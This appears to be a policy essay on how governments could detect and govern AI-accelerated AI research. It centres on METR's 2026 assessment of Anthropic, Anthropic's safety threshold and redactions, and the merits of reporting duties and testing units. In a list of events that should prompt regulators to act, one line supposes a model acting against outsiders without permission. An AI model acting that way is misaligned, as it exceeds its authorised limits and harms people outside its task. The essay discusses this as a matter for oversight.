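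METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half people working full time, then spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

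METR's main measurement uses an index that combines models' scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the ratio fell to 1.4. The lower ratio could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

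METR guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 per cent. If that figure is right, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers told METR that they saw "signs of life".

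Readers have to take much of this on trust. Under the terms of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that there were cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, which would have been useful for a government to know.

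### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company meets it if one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the baseline pace, and automation could plausibly explain a substantial part of the change. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company need only "observe or expect" the doubling. A developer that waited to observe it would act late, because benchmark scores improve only after the research behind them is finished.

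In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was less than a factor of two. METR read the private version of the same risk report, which put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic added there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", as quoted in Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but thought that the models might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking that the models had not.

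Describing 1.97 as "less than two" was defensible, but it would have misled someone deciding whether to prepare for a doubling.

The public learned that Anthropic had met its threshold from a document written for investors. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares, so it must disclose material risks, and investors can sue over misleading statements. In its first filing, on 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models", but did not name those models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration. Two days later Zinner could find no separate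 announcement on the company's website.

METR published its assessment on 5 November, between the two amendments. METR's work may have hastened Anthropic's decision, or the company may have been moving toward it anyway. Anthropic was already describing the threshold as close by 2 November, but it had been reviewing METR's draft for redactions, so the dates don't show whether METR influenced the decision.

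### What each approach would have found

| Approach | When officials would have had a result | What they would have learned | What they would have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded study using legal orders | About November 2027 | The full internal evidence, including forecasts | A year of faster progress |
| Updated review | May and November 2026 | Weaknesses in the company's own case | Anything after each report's evidence date |
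| Reporting duty | Every three months, or within days for investors | The company's conclusion | Most of the evidence behind it |
| Testing unit | February 2026 | That abilities were growing faster | The cause |

The date for the bounded study assumes that the FTC sent orders on the day of Anthropic's announcement and took as long as it did to study AI partnerships. FTC staff could demand the forecasts and computing figures that METR could not publish. They would also see the evidence unredacted, although they would have to withhold much of it from their public report. METR's assessment was also a bounded study, and it came out a week after the work ended. It was fast because Anthropic cooperated and METR already understood the subject. An agency could also have that understanding if it kept specialists on staff.

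METR's reviews of Anthropic's successive risk reports are the closest thing to an updated review of this question. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. The review of the August report came out 113 days after 15 July, the date of the models that METR assessed. A general review would probably not have helped, since the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* used evidence only up to the end of November 2025, about a month into the faster period that METR identified.

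Anthropic's August report had a section on risks from automated research, so the regular risk summaries it must send California may well have covered the subject. But those summaries are confidential, and a faster pace of research does not count as an incident under the state's law.

The testing unit would have been the first to notice that progress had sped up. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) internally estimated a faster trend in February 2026, nine months before Anthropic's announcement, which gave officials who saw the estimate a reason to ask why. They could not have found out through tests, because the answer depends on staff numbers, computing power and how researchers spend their time.

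Testers also need to see models that the public cannot use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument fails once internal models are included. Progress is also becoming harder to measure on public models, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The benchmarks in METR's Anthropic study were also close to their limits. Both the lack of access and the difficulty of measurement will get worse as the subject becomes more important.

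These results suggest a sequence in which a testing unit notices a change, a reporting duty requires the company to explain it, and a legal order compels it to hand over the documents if the explanation is poor. Meanwhile, an updated review can keep the public account accurate.

### Making every developer disclose

METR could study Anthropic because Anthropic agreed. On 26 October, the day of Anthropic's first filing, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The disclosures would give Washington a closer look at this practice while the President's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, works out how the government should deal with developers.

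The biggest benefit of a reporting duty would be coverage. Outsiders have no comparable evidence about the other companies, so a developer that publishes its evidence looks worse than a silent one whose research may be speeding up just as much. The duty would also let officials compare firms, which could help explain why METR's ratio fell to 1.4 when it counted everyone.

The value of better information depends on what lawmakers ask for. A firm could meet a vague duty by reporting the share of its code that AI writes, but officials would learn little from that about the pace of research. METR's data are a better example of what to request: benchmark scores for internal models, computing power by type of training, staff numbers and forecasts. Companies would want to keep nearly all of that confidential, and they have a case for doing so with the computing figures.

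### Which events should prompt a fresh look

Most of the useful action in 2026 followed an event, so agencies would do well to decide in advance which events count. The year's experience suggests these:

- A developer tells anyone, including its investors, that it has met a safety threshold or expects to.
- A testing unit changes its estimate of how fast models are improving by a large amount, as AISI did in February.
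- A model acts against outsiders without permission, whether or not anyone suffers harm.
- A developer withdraws access or drops a check it had agreed to.
- Partners change the terms of a deal that an agency has studied, as Microsoft and OpenAI did four days after the FTC's report.
- A large firm puts a new kind of AI product in front of consumers.

Officials would also need fixed dates, because every trigger on this list depends on someone noticing it and telling them. Anthropic admitted that it had missed an acceleration while it was happening.

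Governments should also write their own thresholds. Anthropic (2026) describes its policy as a voluntary framework, and three versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. The changes may have been minor, and a company ought to revise a policy that is out of date. But if a law relied on the company's threshold, the company could change what the law requires by revising its policy.

The estimate would also have to be robust. According to Mowshowitz, system cards, the technical documents that developers release with new models, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 for its Haiku model. METR then estimated 1.9. If a rule banned something at exactly two, whether it applied would depend on arguments about method. An error in the estimate would do little harm if the rule instead required the company to answer questions at 1.5.

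### Who receives the information and what stays secret

So far the fullest account of acceleration at a frontier developer has gone to METR, a private non-profit with no power to compel or stop developers. By August 2026 METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, roughly seven times the annual budget of the American government's testing centre. It also disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Still, anyone who holds a developer's research secrets becomes a target, and a government body with classified facilities would probably protect those secrets better.

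Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the evidence. A subpoena would work on a company that refused to cooperate. But few congressional committees have staff who could interpret training data, and members would be tempted to publish the striking parts. It would be better for a technical agency to receive the full report and brief the committee.

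The harder choice is which powers to give the agency that receives the information. Companies will have lawyers write careful answers to an agency that can fine them, but they can ignore one with no powers. In American aviation, NASA collects confidential safety reports and the Federal Aviation Administration enforces the rules. A similar arrangement for AI could let a testing unit receive technical reports and ask for more access, while another agency punished companies for false statements or for failing to report. The FTC's current inquiry combines the two roles, because it is demanding documents about safety incidents to look for broken laws. That is a legitimate use of its powers, but it may lead other developers to write less down.

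Anthropic's reason for its redactions is good where it applies. Details of a training method could help a rival move faster, which would worsen the problem officials are worried about. This justifies keeping the method from the public and competitors, but not from a government agency that can protect it. It also does not obviously justify withholding the size and date of the acceleration a company expects, which a minister needs more than anything else in the file.

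METR's terms are a reasonable starting point for what the public should always get: the estimate and its range, a list of the kinds of evidence removed, and a statement of whether the conclusion depends on them. Officials could also list any check that the company refused or dropped. METR noted that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies, a risk that an agency with a legal right to the evidence would not have to weigh.

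### The argument that more information brings premature rules

Some critics think governments should collect less information. They argue that a monitoring unit has to justify its budget, so it will tend to find problems, and politicians who receive a list of problems will want to legislate. The resulting rules would remain even if the technology changed.

The law professor Thibault Schrepel makes a careful case against applying the EU's Digital Markets Act to generative AI in general. The Act imposes fixed duties on large firms for particular services, such as search engines and app stores. Peters (2026) summarises Schrepel's study in *Applying the DMA to Generative AI Would Create a Dangerous 'Taxonomy Trap'*. Schrepel argues that the Act's drafters assumed data stays within one service, while AI developers use it in training, in later adjustment and in a model's memory. The drafters also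 assumed that users reach businesses through stable access points, whereas AI agents choose their connections as they work. They had rankings in mind when they wrote the rules against firms favouring their own products, but a chatbot writes a new answer. He thinks a special category for AI would quickly be out of date, so authorities should judge conduct case by case under ordinary competition law. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology firms, commissioned the study, which is a reason to read it closely, but the three mismatches he identifies are real.

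The critics' best evidence comes from the governments' own record. If Japan had written rules for a chip shortage in October 2024, they would have addressed a problem that its competition authority described as much reduced by the following June. If the United States had drafted a rule against exclusive cloud deals from the FTC's report, it would have had to deal with a different contract within days. California did legislate early, and its definition of an incident did not cover the most important incident of 2026.

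Yet each of these cases also involved old or incomplete information. Japan's officials corrected themselves because they asked again. California's lawmakers chose a bad definition because they knew little about how accidents with AI agents happen, and the state now proposes to widen it because it knows more. In Australia, the ACCC wrote ten reports and was still waiting for its law, so reports do not always lead straight to rules.

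Schrepel's alternative of judging conduct case by case would also need good information, because an authority has to find out about the conduct while it still matters, and companies will not always volunteer it. The worry about premature rules is a strong argument against writing today's measurements into permanent law. It is a much weaker argument against a duty to keep measuring, or against a threshold whose only automatic effect is that a company has to answer questions.
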